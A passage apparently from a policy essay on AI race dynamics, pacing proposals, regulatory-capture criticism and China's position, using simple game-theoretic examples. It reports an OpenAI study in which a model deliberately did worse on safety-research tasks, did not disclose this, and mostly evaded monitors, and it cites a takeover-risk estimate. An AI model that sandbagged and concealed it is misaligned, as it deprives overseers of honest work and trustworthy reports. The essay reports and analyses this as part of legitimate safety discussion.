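The same evidence can therefore slightly restrain a rival or double its incentive to deploy first, depending on how the rival interprets it. Amodei publicly took the interpretation that favors restraint. He warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure and said that milder versions had occurred at Anthropic. That admission makes his warning more credible, because blaming OpenAI alone would have been better for his business.

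The incident is also a partial test of Tan's prediction that a warning shot would not slow the race. It contributed directly to Amodei's call for pacing, which his competitors endorsed, but its effect on the speed of development is much less clear. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. The estimate does not isolate the months after the incident, so it cannot show whether the warning slowed anyone down.

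METR's estimate also revealed how fast a leading company is moving. Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. But a close competitor could read the estimate as a reason to speed up before Anthropic gets too far ahead.

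OpenAI's November report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, is more relevant to how fast waiting reduces the risk. OpenAI found that one of its models did worse work on tasks presented as safety research, that the model's output didn't disclose this, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown almost no such gap. The finding suggests that using AI to speed up safety research, as many developers plan to do, may help less than they expected.

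The finding could affect the incentive to race in two opposite ways. It raises the estimated danger of deploying such a model, which favours restraint, but it also suggests slower safety progress, which makes pacing less attractive. In the earlier example of two pacing firms, the effect of slower progress was stronger and both firms raced. If developers can fix the problem quickly, the effect of greater danger should matter more.

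OpenAI's report and METR's August investigation cannot support a safety ranking because neither applies the same tests to every company's models. A company that looks harder for failures, or publishes more of them, may appear less safe than one that says nothing. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The two reports' findings are better evidence that the leading developers share a problem than that one of them is safer than the others.

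### Who should set the pace?

Critics of the July statement accused its signatories of seeking favourable regulation, signalling virtue and being naive about China. They also asked why the industry, which could stop the work itself, wanted Washington to stop it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says all these criticisms have merit.

A slowdown could benefit the companies that are already ahead. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in a market with few competitors unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks large companies do not need to capture AI rules because they created them. Competing companies may also need an exemption from competition law to agree on a slower pace, and Hanley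 and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse".

These critics may be right about the motives, but a profitable slowdown can still reduce the risk. In the RAND model, joint restraint is easier to sustain when careful development pays well in the meantime. The objection is stronger against a rule that burdens new companies but does not limit how fast the leaders train and use their own models, because such a rule would protect profits without doing much to prevent a disaster.

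David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. This test is too harsh, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may have good reason not to slow down alone. Anthropic's November delay partly meets the challenge, but it is too small a sacrifice to rule out the motive Sacks suspects.

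*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of models. As Tan's discussion showed, liability works better for accidents that companies would survive than for a disaster that nobody could pay for. Amodei wants regulation as well as the existing liability rules.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but subordinate to his commercial ambitions. He objects that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic and could change whenever they got in its way. He also doubts that the embedded evaluators would have the power of bank supervisors, which comes from the government requiring banks to admit them. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill, or hopes to work there, may go easy on it.

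In the earlier example of an independent test, a positive result raised the chance of a flaw from 20% to 82%. An all-clear from the same test would lower it to about 3% if the evaluator published every result, but only to about 12% if the evaluator hid half of the positive ones. A published positive result would be equally informative in both cases. Positive results from evaluators who lack independence may therefore still be useful, but rivals should trust their all-clears much less.

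### China's position

Pacing among American companies does not bind their Chinese competitors. Berkowitz wrote in September that no one in China was having the same "we'd-better-stop moment", though the article quotes no Chinese official or developer. But the Chinese government has acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States and other countries, which warns that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and mentions problems of control. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence.

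Ding's comparison leaves the question of pacing open, because good brakes let a driver go faster. Both statements also predate the events of 2026. They suggest that Chinese leaders see some danger, but not that those leaders think q is above their own q*, or that they would hold if American companies did. The two governments have at least begun to communicate. In September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay.

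Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether American companies should pause before China agrees to do the same. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable worldwide freeze that included China. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and to resume as slowly as they safely can if negotiations fail.

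Lifland's proposal requires less confidence that China will also hold than a permanent decision to hold would. Suppose q is 20%, and a trial pause lowers the United States' payoff by 0.2 if China ignores it. If China pauses too, both sides get 0, instead of the −1.8 they would get if both deployed. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that China responds is above 10%, compared with 44% for an irreversible decision to hold. But the loss from a failed trial stays small only if the American lead is long enough and the United States can quickly tell whether China has stopped.

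American safety policy may also look like part of the competition. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) criticises the growing ties between AI developers and national security agencies. An executive order issued two days before Anthropic's June proposal directed agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models need special attention. It also set up voluntary early access for the government. Classified tests may help American officials, but they cannot give China the public evidence that an agreement would require.

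In a comment on the employees' statement, Ilya Sutskever says pacing will work only if it is international. This is true if any developer's system could cause the disaster, or if a Chinese company would soon take the lead. A slowdown by American companies alone could still reduce the risk if they used part of their lead for safety work they would otherwise skip.

### What the companies privately believe

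Public statements cannot show which game executives think they are in. In his second essay, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable." "Infeasible" is a judgment about what others will do, which fits a stag hunt in which he does not trust China to keep to a pause. "Undesirable" suggests that he might not want a pause even if everyone joined it. A week later, Betz reported that Amodei conditionally supported a worldwide freeze, which fits the stag hunt better. Amodei may have meant that only a one-sided pause was undesirable, or he may have been answering a different question.

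Outsiders' guesses about Amodei's estimates lead to different games. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that Amodei sees an 80% chance of success if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. These are the odds in the earlier example of the saviour premium, where deploying first is worthwhile only if the rival would otherwise deploy. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic gets there first. At 1%, with W = 1 and D = 9, deploying would be worth 0.9 even if every rival held, so no assurance about rivals would persuade Anthropic to hold. Both guesses are consistent with his public support for pacing and his refusal to stop alone.

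The record also contains little evidence of how widely others hold these beliefs. Employees chose whether to sign the July statement or speak to Mills, and those who disagreed had less reason to do either. Executives have to consider investors, regulators and recruits when they speak publicly, and a company's decision may be a compromise among people with very different estimates.

Choices that require a sacrifice will be more informative than further essays. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. If Anthropic does so while a close competitor starts a similar training run, that will be much better evidence that it is willing to hold than the first six weeks were. If it starts on schedule, outsiders will need to know what standard it set and whether independent evaluators agree that it met that standard.
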